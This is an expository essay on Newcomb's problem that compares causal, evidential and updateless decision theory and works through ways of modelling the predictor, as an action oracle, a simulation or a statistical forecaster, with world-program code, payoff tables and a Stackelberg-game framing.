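# Modelling the predictor in Newcomb's problem: as an oracle or as a simulation

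## Newcomb's problem, its payoffs and the idea of a world program

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast this choice. If it expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box, and if it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

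The physicist William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, in his essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes are opaque in Nozick's version. The visible $1,000 is a later convention and makes no difference to the arithmetic. Nozick called the predictor a "Being", and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, made it Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that had been right all 100 times so far. To discourage the agent from evading prediction by letting a random event decide, Nozick also stipulated that the Being leaves the million-dollar box empty if it predicts that the agent will do this.

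| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two arguments, two theories

The argument for taking both boxes compares the entries in each column. The money is already in place whatever the forecast was, and the bottom entry in each column is $1,000 higher than the top one. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. The argument for taking one box compares expected payoffs. One-boxers almost always find the million and two-boxers almost always find an empty box, so an agent can expect about $1,000,000 from taking one box and about $1,000 from taking both.

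Each side generally understands the other's argument but isn't persuaded by it. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) printed Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers trying to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both, while the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up. By contrast, more professional philosophers favoured two boxes (39.0 percent) than one (31.2 percent) in a 2020 survey.

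Each argument has a general theory behind it. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Nothing the agent does now can change q, so CDT uses the same q for both acts:

- one box: q × 1,000,000
- both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The second line is larger by $1,000 for every value of q, so CDT two-boxes even if the predictor is certain to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent who one-boxes and collects the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

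Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on its being the act chosen. Here the agent's own choice counts as evidence about the forecast. Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, and equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take two. Then the expected payoffs are:

- one box: a × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

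The second line holds because a two-boxer gets the visible $1,000 for sure and finds the million only when the predictor has made a mistake. EDT takes one box when

a × 1,000,000 > (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Moving the a terms to one side gives 2,000,000 × a > 1,001,000, so a > 0.5005.

A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough to make the two theories disagree. At 90 percent accuracy, the evidential calculation gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the theories disagree at any accuracy above 55 percent (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). Nozick himself thought that people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and that at 60 percent accuracy everybody would take both boxes. Neal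 thinks Nozick was wrong, and many later papers use predictors that are 90 or 95 percent accurate, which suggests that the dispute doesn't depend on near-certainty.

Neal specifies that a must be the agent's own probability that the forecast is correct, given the act and everything else the agent knows, rather than just the predictor's overall success rate. If the agent has private information that bears on the forecast, the predictor's success rate with other people may be the wrong value to use.

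Nozick's main objection to the evidential calculation, which he repeated in Gardner's column, is a case about a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of a painful disease caused by a dominant gene, and a well-confirmed theory links that gene to a tendency towards scholarship. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to baseball. But choosing the academic career would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he takes up baseball to make an early death less likely. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", which seems right, since the son's career has no influence on who his father was. One-boxers then have to explain how their own reasoning differs. Nozick added that a clear case doesn't settle an unclear one just by resembling it.

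### Choosing a policy in advance

The choice can also be judged before the situation begins, by comparing policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every input the agent may receive. Newcomb's problem has only one input, the sight of the two boxes, so a policy is just "take one", "take both" or some mixture. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff when judged beforehand, counting its effect on the prediction. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that if the predictor is right 75 percent of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

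As Yudkowsky observes, causal decision theorists agree that an agent who can commit to one-boxing before Omega examines it should do so, because the commitment causes the box to be full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes. Causal decision theorists and one-boxers disagree about whether the merits of the policy also justify the act.

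How early "in advance" must be depends on the predictor. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a forecast made from the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent who deliberates at any time after birth will still prefer two-boxing, even as a policy, because the predictor already has the DNA sample. To avoid this problem, Cooper and colleagues read "ex ante optimal" in an evidential sense, so that the policy counts as correlated with the forecast whatever the mechanism. The term has that sense from here on.

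### The world as a program that calls the agent

The discussion so far treats the predictor as a number, a. To say more, we need to write down what the predictor does, and Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), on the forum LessWrong, provides a convenient notation. Dai takes the point of view of a decision algorithm S, which has access to its own source code and must return an output when given an input X, which stands for all its memories and sensory data. Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on this input instead of Z.

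The most direct consequence of S returning Y on input X is that every program that calls S with input X receives Y. Anyone who knows such a program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences of Y are a wider class. A program may not call S but instead call a differently written procedure, S′, that always returns the same output as S. Settling the output of S also settles the output of S′ and everything that depends on it. The physical universe fits the same scheme, as a very large program that runs S somewhere inside it. A world program, in this sense, is a program that describes the whole situation, contains or calls the agent's decision procedure, and returns the payoff.

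The resulting rule became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent chooses the output of its decision procedure by considering the consequences of that output everywhere the procedure, or an equivalent one, is computed. In Dai's version, S has a list of the programs it cares about and a utility function over how they run. For each possible output, S forms a probability distribution over the histories of those programs, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, and how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. For the latter, the post assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine".

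Dai's algorithm is called "updateless" because it never discards the branches of the world that its input seems to rule out. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai's program starts the agent with $100. If the prediction is reliable, an S that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an S that refuses ends with $100 either way. An agent that saw heads and reasoned only about the heads branch would keep its $100. Dai's S pays because it still considers the tails branch, which contains a line that depends on what S does when it sees heads.

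That line is a call to a function named Omega_Predict, and Dai doesn't show its contents. The post says only that the AI would have to look inside and try to work out how accurate it is. Newcomb's problem has the same gap. As a world program it comes to five lines:

```
def world():
    prediction = ...
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = S("boxes")
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
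```

Everything here follows from the statement of the problem except the second line. There are two obvious ways to fill it.

If the line is `prediction = oracle()`, it calls an action oracle, an idea from 2009. The oracle is a black box whose specification guarantees that it returns what the agent will choose. The agent can rely on this guarantee but has no code to inspect.

If the line is `prediction = S("boxes")`, it runs a second copy of the agent's own procedure on the same input. The agent can read and reason about this code without running it, and may have to consider whether it is the copy that this line runs.

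Either way, the program pays $1,000,000 if S returns "one" and $1,000 if S returns "two", so UDT one-boxes. CDT in its usual form holds the value of `opaque` fixed and varies only `choice`, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) gives a program for the evidential calculation. It draws the prediction and the choice separately and at random, then uses an "observe" statement to discard every run in which they differ. This builds in the correlation between prediction and choice without modelling its source. The prizes are smaller, and in the remaining runs taking both boxes pays $1 and taking one pays $10.

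Newcomb's problem differs from Nozick's case of the unknown father in how the prediction and the gene are set. In the simplest program for the father case, the line that sets the gene contains no call to S and nothing equivalent to S. Changing what S returns therefore doesn't change the gene, so UDT lets the son become an academic. The verdict in Newcomb's problem likewise depends on what stands to the right of `prediction =`, which the following sections discuss.

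### What a program can find out about another program

In computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve, an oracle is a black box that a program can query to get the right answer to any instance of some fixed problem in a single step. The definition doesn't require an explanation of how the oracle works, and the problem may even be one that no program can solve.

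The best-known problem of that kind is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. The proof that no program can do this in every case goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 and is by contradiction. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. D loops forever if H answers "yes" and stops if H answers "no". When D is run on its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so no such H exists. This argument doesn't rule out an oracle for the halting problem, because the oracle answers only for ordinary programs, and a version of D that queries the oracle isn't one.

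Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result beyond halting. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

"Takes one box when shown Newcomb's problem" is a property of this kind, and no general method can detect it. Given any program p and input i, we can build an agent that first runs p on i, ignores the result, and then takes one box. This agent one-boxes if p halts on i, and otherwise never chooses. A program that could determine whether any given agent one-boxes would therefore solve the halting problem.

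The theorem rules out only methods that work for every program, so a predictor can still be right about one particular agent. If S always finishes, the predictor can find its output by running it. The same limit applies to the agent, which has no general method for working out what the world program would pay for each of the agent's possible outputs, because that is also a question about what a program computes.

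## Establishing how the predictor gets its answer

The second line of the world program must produce the forecast, so the first step is to find out how much of that line the problem description supplies. The usual description gives the payoffs, a success rate and the order of events (forecast, filling of the boxes, choice), but not how the predictor makes the forecast.

How the predictor gets its answer can change which choice a decision theory recommends, even if the success rate stays the same. Suppose a predictor has been right 100 times out of 100. It may be a conjuror who slips the million into the box after seeing which boxes the agent takes. The choice then causally determines the contents, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. Or the predictor may have judged each person by occupation and family background. In that case nothing the agent does in the room affects the contents,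 and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

### What a genuine Newcomb problem requires

Neal lists thirteen conditions, most of which other writers take for granted. The participants are people, drawn from a population that includes both one-boxers and two-boxers and at least some who think carefully. The predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future. It examines each participant without disturbing their thinking, makes its forecast and fills the boxes, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. After that, the participant has ample time to deliberate and is free to reconsider any earlier opinion. Participants play once and care only about the money. The predictor has the same probability, a, of being right about one-boxers as about two-boxers, and participants have good evidence for this. Each participant, taking all their private knowledge into account, must also assign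 probability a to the forecast being correct.

The condition about time to deliberate excludes some proposals, including an experiment in Slezak's *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013) that would be easy to run. As Neal describes the idea, brain recordings can reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal calls such a short gap "ridiculous" because nearly all the deliberation would come before the forecast and could causally influence it.

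A description of the problem can also leave open whether the predictor acts before or after the choice. In Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, the predictor sometimes fills the box in advance and sometimes waits to see the choice. A second, very reliable predictor announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor has yet to move, or the agent will take one box and the first predictor has already moved. An agent who reasons causally then has reason to reverse whichever choice they expect to make. If they expect to take both boxes, they should conclude that taking only one would cause the first predictor to put in the million, but if they expect to take one, they should conclude that the contents are already settled and that taking both would yield $1,000 more.

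The condition about private knowledge is the easiest to break by accident. Neal's example comes from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle who is right 99 percent of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and her classmates all favour two boxes. She can work out that her opaque box is empty before she chooses, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. She should then take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

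### The 2009 list of mechanisms

In the LessWrong post *Formalizing Newcomb's*, cousin_it (2009) proposed to settle the problem by listing the ways Omega might work. cousin_it listed four types, a commenter, Paul Crowley, added a fifth, and cousin_it then named all five.

| Type | How it gets the answer | Verdict in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Reads the choice from the future through a time loop | One box: the choice causes the contents |
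| Simulator | Runs the agent's decision algorithm | One box: the agent may be the simulated copy |
| Terminating | Scans the brain and calculates a forecast, always finishing, without a simulation | Impossible: the agent could build the same scanner and defy it |
| Singleton | As above, but the universe has room for only one such device | No mathematical model, so nothing to discuss |
| Cheating | Puts the million in after the choice | One box |

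According to cousin_it, the paradox "utterly disappears" given any concrete implementation, because each one makes some part of the story false. With a time loop, whether the money is there depends on what the agent does. With a simulator, Omega has not yet made its prediction, at least for the copy inside the simulation.

This works for the temporal, simulator and cheating types, where the agent, or a copy of it, chooses before the box's contents are final. It works less well for the other two. cousin_it doesn't analyse the singleton type, and dismisses the terminating type because of the contradiction with the scanner. But Yudkowsky said the terminating type was the one he had in mind. He pointed out that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent Omega from predicting humans. People seem strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem, and anyone with an understandable reason for their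 final choice is fairly easy to model at a high level.

Other commenters denied that the mechanism mattered. brianm argued that the contradiction shows only that a scanner can't be perfect, and that one which works 99.9999999 percent of the time is as good as perfect for this purpose. He would take one box whatever the method, unless he was confident he could bluff Omega. Vladimir Nesov held that the agent need only consider that Omega is usually right. Even cousin_it would take one box if the mechanism were unknown, because the temporal and simulator types seemed easier to imagine than the terminating type and so deserved most of the probability.

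The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the thread that the mechanism may well matter, and gave an example of why a track record isn't enough. Suppose Omega uses a quantum random process to decide whether to put the million in, then destroys the world if the agent's choice doesn't match. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every surviving observer sees a perfect record, whatever the chance r that the million goes in. One-boxers survive in a fraction r of the worlds and two-boxers in a fraction 1 − r. At r = 1/2, both choices are equally safe and one-boxing pays more, so Ord takes one box. But if r is 1/1000, one-boxing destroys 999 worlds in every thousand, while two-boxing destroys one.

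Few people will change their view of Newcomb's problem because of a device that destroys worlds. Neal makes the same point with a predictor that needs only questionnaires and a computer.

### Predicting from statistics

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as birthplace, education, height and brain volume. It has good estimates of how many people in each category take one box. The obvious rule is to forecast the more common choice in each category, but this usually gives unequal accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers. The predictor can even them out by making some of its forecasts at random. For each category, let w be its share of the population, q the fraction of its members who take one box, and p the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. Then:

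- accuracy for one-boxers: the sum of p × q × w over all categories, divided by the sum of q × w
- accuracy for two-boxers: the sum of (1 − p) × (1 − q) × w, divided by the sum of (1 − q) × w

Neal's first example has two categories. The obvious rule correctly predicts 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. The best rule that is equally accurate for both groups correctly predicts 77.0 percent of each, using the values of p below. The last two rows give the expected payoffs for someone who knows their category.

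| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population (w) | 80% | 20% |
| Members who take one box (q) | 5% | 55% |
| Chance of a one-box forecast (p) | 13.9% | 100% |
| Expected payoff, one box | $139,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected payoff, both boxes | $140,000 | $1,001,000 |

In an example with three categories, the predictor reaches 70.7 percent accuracy. In another, it reaches 94.1 percent with very crude information. A tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40 percent take one box, and everyone outside that category takes both. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94.1 percent of the category, even though most of its members take both boxes, and two-boxing for everyone else. High accuracy in Neal's sense therefore doesn't require much insight into any individual.

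The predictor still has to find the values of q. Asking people what they would do isn't reliable, so Neal imagines a rich and unscrupulous predictor who uses faked evidence of its accuracy to convince a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem, then records their choices. Those choices may depend on what people believe about the predictor. In experiments with a guaranteed reward of $1, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that 41 of 100 participants took one box when facing a supposed AI prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when facing a random mechanism. So the predictor must repeat the sampling, adjusting the accuracy it advertises, until it can achieve the accuracy that people believe it has. Neal admits that the two accuracies might match only at 50 percent, but thinks this unlikely.

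There is a little evidence that such predictions are possible. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. Of these participants, 65 percent took one box. Looking back at the data, Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly identified 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky tested the rule on the same 40 people they used to choose it. But the evidential threshold is only 50.05 percent, and one-boxing probably varies between groups of people, as other habits do.

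Private knowledge is a bigger obstacle. Anyone who knows their category and its value of p learns nothing from their own choice, as the table shows. Partial knowledge is less of a problem. Suppose participants hear that the predictor is 70 percent accurate and have no idea which way the two categories lean. A member of a category with 80 percent of the population should put the chance of a correct forecast at 71.7 percent, and a member of the smaller category at 63.1 percent. With more definite expectations about the categories, the figure falls as low as 28.7 percent in one of Neal's cases. The predictor can reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret, or by using traits that people don't know they have, such as gene variants. Neal claims only that we can imagine such a study without science fiction and ask what a participant ought to do, not that anyone will run one.

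### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal approaches the answer through an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. If most people in the population are one-boxers, it puts the million in every participant's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80 percent, but not which choice it favours. Someone who starts with even odds and considers themselves typical will treat their own choice as evidence. If they take one box, their probability that the majority does the same is

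0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000, the same as with an individual predictor of 80 percent accuracy. But everyone in a given population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers in that population always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The one-boxers' usual challenge to two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", therefore fails here.

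This variant violates one of Neal's conditions, because the predictor is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone else. It still meets the condition on the participant's own probabilities, which the evidential argument depends on.

Neal then returns to individual forecasts and imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry, and some of these differences influence how people reason about boxes. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time, perhaps because it uses church membership lists or bowling scores. A participant who knew exactly how these influences worked would see that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. This is true for every possible set of influences, so Neal concludes that it is also true for a participant who doesn't know which set is real. The table above has the same structure. Taking both boxes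 is better in category 1 and in category 2, but a participant who uses EDT and doesn't know their category values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects this step. He argues that the agent's act is evidence about the box before the agent learns the details but not afterwards, so these are different problems and may have different answers. Ahmed says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. He is right that a committed evidential theorist needn't accept the step. Neal's argument is better suited to people who one-box in Newcomb's problem but wouldn't base a harmless choice on what it indicates about their genes, as most people wouldn't in Nozick's case of the unknown father.

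UDT treats Neal's predictor much like the gene in that case. The second line of the world program becomes something like `prediction = table[category]`, where the table comes from other people's past choices. That line doesn't call S, so UDT ordinarily takes both boxes. But if the sample includes people whose reasoning is equivalent to S, changing the output of S would change some entries in the table. One-boxing is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a one-box forecast by more than 0.1 percentage points, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000. With a large and varied sample, the increase is probably too small.

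### Does near-perfect accuracy require a simulation?

Neal expects more categories to improve the forecasts, but only up to a point. A description of one person's brain down to the strength of individual synapses matches nobody the predictor has data on, so general patterns are of little help. Some people's choices may also depend on whether they recall a particular memory, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that to be right 99.99 percent of the time, the predictor must simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, together with the room. A perfect simulation is impossible even in principle, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly. Neal thinks a close one is probably possible in principle, though it might sometimes choose differently from the real participant.

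If this is right, then on Neal's view of consciousness the simulated participant is also conscious and can't tell that it is simulated, so even CDT recommends taking one box. (With several unreliable simulations, a participant may do slightly better by randomising.) The two theories would then agree when the predictor almost never fails, which is when the intuition for one-boxing is strongest.

People who argued about the terminating type in 2009 had already disagreed over this. One commenter, smoofra, felt that any scan detailed enough to predict a person's actions amounts to simulating them. Another, SoullessAutomaton, replied by predicting that smoofra wouldn't commit suicide in the next 24 hours, and asked whether that was a simulation. It plainly wasn't, but the prediction was also easy, and someone else suggested giving smoofra a good reason to prove it wrong. JGWeissman tried to define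 "simulation" and found that every method of prediction he could think of might count as one, even guessing. Neal's claim needs a narrower meaning, because his argument depends on whether the process contains someone who could wonder whether they are the real participant.

In this narrower sense, the claim fails for programs. Consider an agent that spends a year on a calculation and then takes one box whether the result is even or odd. If the calculation is sure to end, a predictor can forecast the choice with certainty by reading the last lines of the code, without running any of it. More generally, proving what a program returns may take far fewer steps than running it. Neal sets artificial agents aside as a different problem, noting that a predictor could copy one exactly and run the copy on a faster computer, but the example above suggests that the predictor might not need to run a copy.

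For humans the claim is more plausible, though it depends on who takes part. Suppose a predictor is always right about people with settled opinions, who are the majority, and guesses about the rest, getting half of them right. To be 99.99 percent accurate, it could face at most 2 undecided people in every 10,000. An ordinary population is unlikely to be that settled, but a predictor that chooses its participants could turn the undecided away. In the 2009 thread, orthonormal suggested an Omega that doesn't offer the game to anyone whose choice would produce a contradiction, and the same filter would work for anyone hard to read. Neal's conditions allow a restricted population as long as it includes one-boxers, two-boxers and some careful thinkers. Near-perfect accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the predictor runs a simulation. The agent would also have to know how the predictor selects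 people.

A CDT agent can have reason to take one box when the predictor simulates it, because it might be the simulated copy. If the predictor instead analyses the agent's code without running it, there is no such copy, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. A UDT agent still takes one box, because the result of a correct analysis of its code, S, depends on what S returns.

### Two games in one description

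Wolpert and Benford (2013), in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*, argue that the description is ambiguous at a more basic level. Their earlier preprint, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010), sets out the argument with just two variables, the agent's choice y and the forecast g. The two sides of the debate, they say, are playing different games, each with its own way of building the joint probability P(y, g), the probability of each combination of choice and forecast:

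- the forecast depends on the choice: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)
- the two are independent: P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g)

In the first game, the predictor fixes P(g | y), the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the agent fixes P(y). The evidential calculation then applies, and taking one box is better if the predictor is accurate enough. In the second game, the predictor fixes P(g), and the agent chooses P(y) without affecting P(g), so the dominance argument applies and taking both boxes is better. Each game has a clear answer, and on this view the paradox comes from trying to play both at once.

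The games are incompatible. Let the agent take one box with probability z, strictly between 0 and 1, and let the predictor have accuracy a. After a one-box forecast, the odds of one-boxing against two-boxing are a × z to (1 − a) × (1 − z). After a two-box forecast, they are (1 − a) × z to a × (1 − z). If the choice is independent of the forecast, these odds are equal, so a² = (1 − a)², which holds only when a = 0.5. At any higher accuracy, the choice can be independent of the forecast only if the agent is certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the dispute does not depend on perfect prediction.

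They also observe that time does not appear in these formulas, so the predictor could just as well make its "forecast" after the choice, perhaps by watching. Someone playing the second game would then have to believe that they could hide their choice completely from the observer.

Neal objects that the second game isn't Newcomb's problem. If choice and forecast are independent, the predictor lacks the skill that defines the problem. Two-boxers can accept that the predictor is skilled, because CDT requires only that the choice doesn't cause the forecast, and two things can be correlated without either causing the other.

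The two-category example supports this. Overall, 15 percent of people take one box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 31.1 percent. If choice and forecast were independent, 4.7 percent of people would both take one box and be forecast to do so, but the actual figure is 11.6 percent. Within each category, however, choice and forecast are independent, and neither causes the other. Their common cause is whatever puts people in a category and shapes how its members choose. Wolpert and Benford's two-variable model leaves out this third factor, so it makes it look as if two-boxers must deny the correlation.

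Neal's objection to the second game as a reading of Newcomb's problem succeeds, but Wolpert and Benford are right that the usual description doesn't determine a model. *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, a later paper in *Synthese*, offers a correction to their proof but agrees that Newcomb's original wording lacks the necessary causal information. An accuracy of 77 percent could come from statistics about categories, or from a perfect copy of the agent whose answer an assistant misreads 23 percent of the time. The two cases can have the same joint probabilities even though the second line of the world program is quite different.

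### Questions to ask about any predictor

1. When does the predictor settle its forecast, and can anyone change the boxes afterwards?
2. What does it examine: the population, the person's history, the brain or the source code?
3. Does it run the agent's decision procedure, or anything that must return the same output?
4. If it doesn't, does its forecast still depend on what that procedure returns, for example through a proof about the code?
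5. How accurate is it about one-boxers and two-boxers separately, and does this particular agent have private information that would change those figures?
6. Does it make a forecast for everyone, or does it turn some people away?
7. What does it do about an agent who tosses a coin? Nozick's rule leaves the box empty. Neal finds that as arbitrary as penalising anyone who uses logarithms, and cites an alternative from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: if the agent will one-box with probability p, the predictor puts the million in with probability p.
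8. Can the agent see the forecast, or work it out by the same method?

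## Writing the predictor as an oracle call

The shortest way to complete the line `prediction = ...` is to call something that returns the right answer, and leave out how it works. cousin_it proposed this in 2009, in a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The proposal takes the form of a programming tournament. A player submits a program, the agent, which outputs a row of a payoff matrix. The world program outputs a column, and the row and column together determine the payoff. The rules are:

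- The agent receives the source code of the world program as its input.
- The world program doesn't receive the agent's source code. It may, however, contain calls to an action oracle, which always returns what the agent will output.
- The oracle is opaque. The agent can see where the world program calls it, but can't look inside it or run it.

The agent can't run the world program as it stands, because it would get stuck at the first oracle call. What it can do is replace every call with one of its possible actions, run the program on that assumption, and note the payoff. It repeats this for each action and outputs the one that pays most. cousin_it called this "conditional simulation". For Newcomb's problem it looks like this:

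```
def world():
    return "full" if oracle() == "one" else "empty"

def agent(source):
    value = {}
    for action in ["one", "two"]:
        column = run(source, action)   # action replaces every oracle()
        value[action] = payoff[action][column]
    return max(value, key=value.get)
```

| Action in place of the call | Column | Row | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | full | one box | $1,000,000 |
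| "two" | empty | both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent outputs "one". In the real run the oracle also returns "one", so the box is full and the agent collects $1,000,000. The agent never considers the matrix's $0 and $1,001,000 payoffs, because it uses the same action for the oracle's answer and for its own row.

### What the oracle assumes and what it saves

The oracle must always have a correct answer to return, and in the tournament it does, as long as the agent finishes. The agent's output depends on the text of the world program, which contains the word `oracle()` but not the oracle's answer, so the answer can't influence the choice it describes. An agent that learned the answer first could do the opposite and make the answer wrong, so predictions revealed to the agent need separate treatment. The same problem arises when the agent can query the oracle, and reflective oracles deal with it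 by randomising.

The substitution step makes the less obvious assumption that the oracle's guarantee also covers actions the agent considers but doesn't take. Strictly, the guarantee covers only what the agent actually outputs. An agent that one-boxes has also considered a run in which it two-boxes and the oracle returns "two", and that run never happens. Extending the guarantee to that run is natural, since the agent doesn't yet know which action it will take and the guarantee will hold for whichever one it takes. But causal decision theorists reject this extension. They would say that if this agent had taken both boxes, the forecast would have been wrong.

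Writing the predictor as an oracle call avoids infinite recursion. If the line were `prediction = S("boxes")` and S tried to choose by running the world program from the top, the program would call S, which would run the program again, and so on forever. Conditional simulation instead needs only two short runs.

cousin_it's agent only has to search the text for `oracle()`, so it also doesn't have to recognise copies of itself. Dai's decision procedure must find every call to S or an equivalent program, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that.

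Third, writing the predictor as an oracle call excludes some odd problems. The world program has access to the agent only through the oracle, so the payoff can't depend on anything about the agent except its output. For example, the tournament can't include a world that pays a dollar if the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant wanted to exclude such cases, arguing that they aren't decision problems at all. Another replied that a human mind does run inside the universe it is trying to control, so the exclusion is convenient but not always realistic.

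### An ordinary simulator behind the call

Because the agent never looks inside the oracle, the organiser can build it from ordinary parts. cousin_it suggested a simulator that gets the agent's source code through a back door in the tournament software:

1. The organiser starts the world program, which runs until it reaches `oracle()`.
2. The organiser pauses it and runs the agent on the world program's source code.
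3. The agent makes its two substituted runs and outputs "one".
4. The organiser resumes the world program with "one" as the oracle's answer, and the program returns "full".
5. The organiser runs the agent again, this time for the real payoff, and it outputs "one".

This always ends, because the agent replaces the call instead of running it.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains working code of this sort, for agents that learn from rewards. The environment creates a copy of the agent and uses it to predict how the agent would behave in circumstances that haven't occurred, such as if every reward so far had been zero. The copy must have had the same training as the real agent, or the predictions may be wrong. In environments like these, one-boxing is the optimal strategy for Newcomb's problem.

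So the same machinery can sit behind both models, which differ only in whether the modeller shows the agent the simulator's code.

A simulator keeps the oracle's guarantee only for agents that behave the same way every time. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the runs in steps 2 and 5 will give different results half the time, unless the organiser uses the same random numbers for both.

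### The agent as first mover

The agent's output determines the oracle's answer, so the game is structured as if the agent moves first and the predictor responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the leader commits to an action and can't go back on it, and the follower sees this commitment before choosing.

To compare this with a game of simultaneous moves, suppose the predictor earns 1 point for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the predictor's:

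| | Forecast: two-boxing | Forecast: one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $1,000; 1 | $1,001,000; 0 |
| One box | $0; 0 | $1,000,000; 1 |

If the two move simultaneously, taking both boxes dominates. The predictor can work this out, forecasts two-boxing, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent commits first, the game becomes a tree:

```
agent commits to
 |
 +-- one box ------> forecast "one" --> box full ---> $1,000,000
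 |
 +-- both boxes ---> forecast "two" --> box empty --> $1,000
```

A predictor that wants its point never takes the other branches, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and commits to one box.

Conitzer illustrates the advantage of commitment with a small game that has this structure. The dominant row gives the leader 1 or 3, the other row gives 0 or 2, and the follower gets 1 for choosing the column that matches the leader's row. These are the payoffs of a Newcomb problem with a visible prize of 1 and a hidden prize of 2. The leader gets 1 when the players move simultaneously and 2 when the leader can commit. Conitzer adds that announcing the dominated row isn't enough, because without a binding commitment the leader would switch to the dominant row to collect one more unit, and the follower would expect that. According to CDT, someone standing in front of the boxes should likewise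 take the extra unit.

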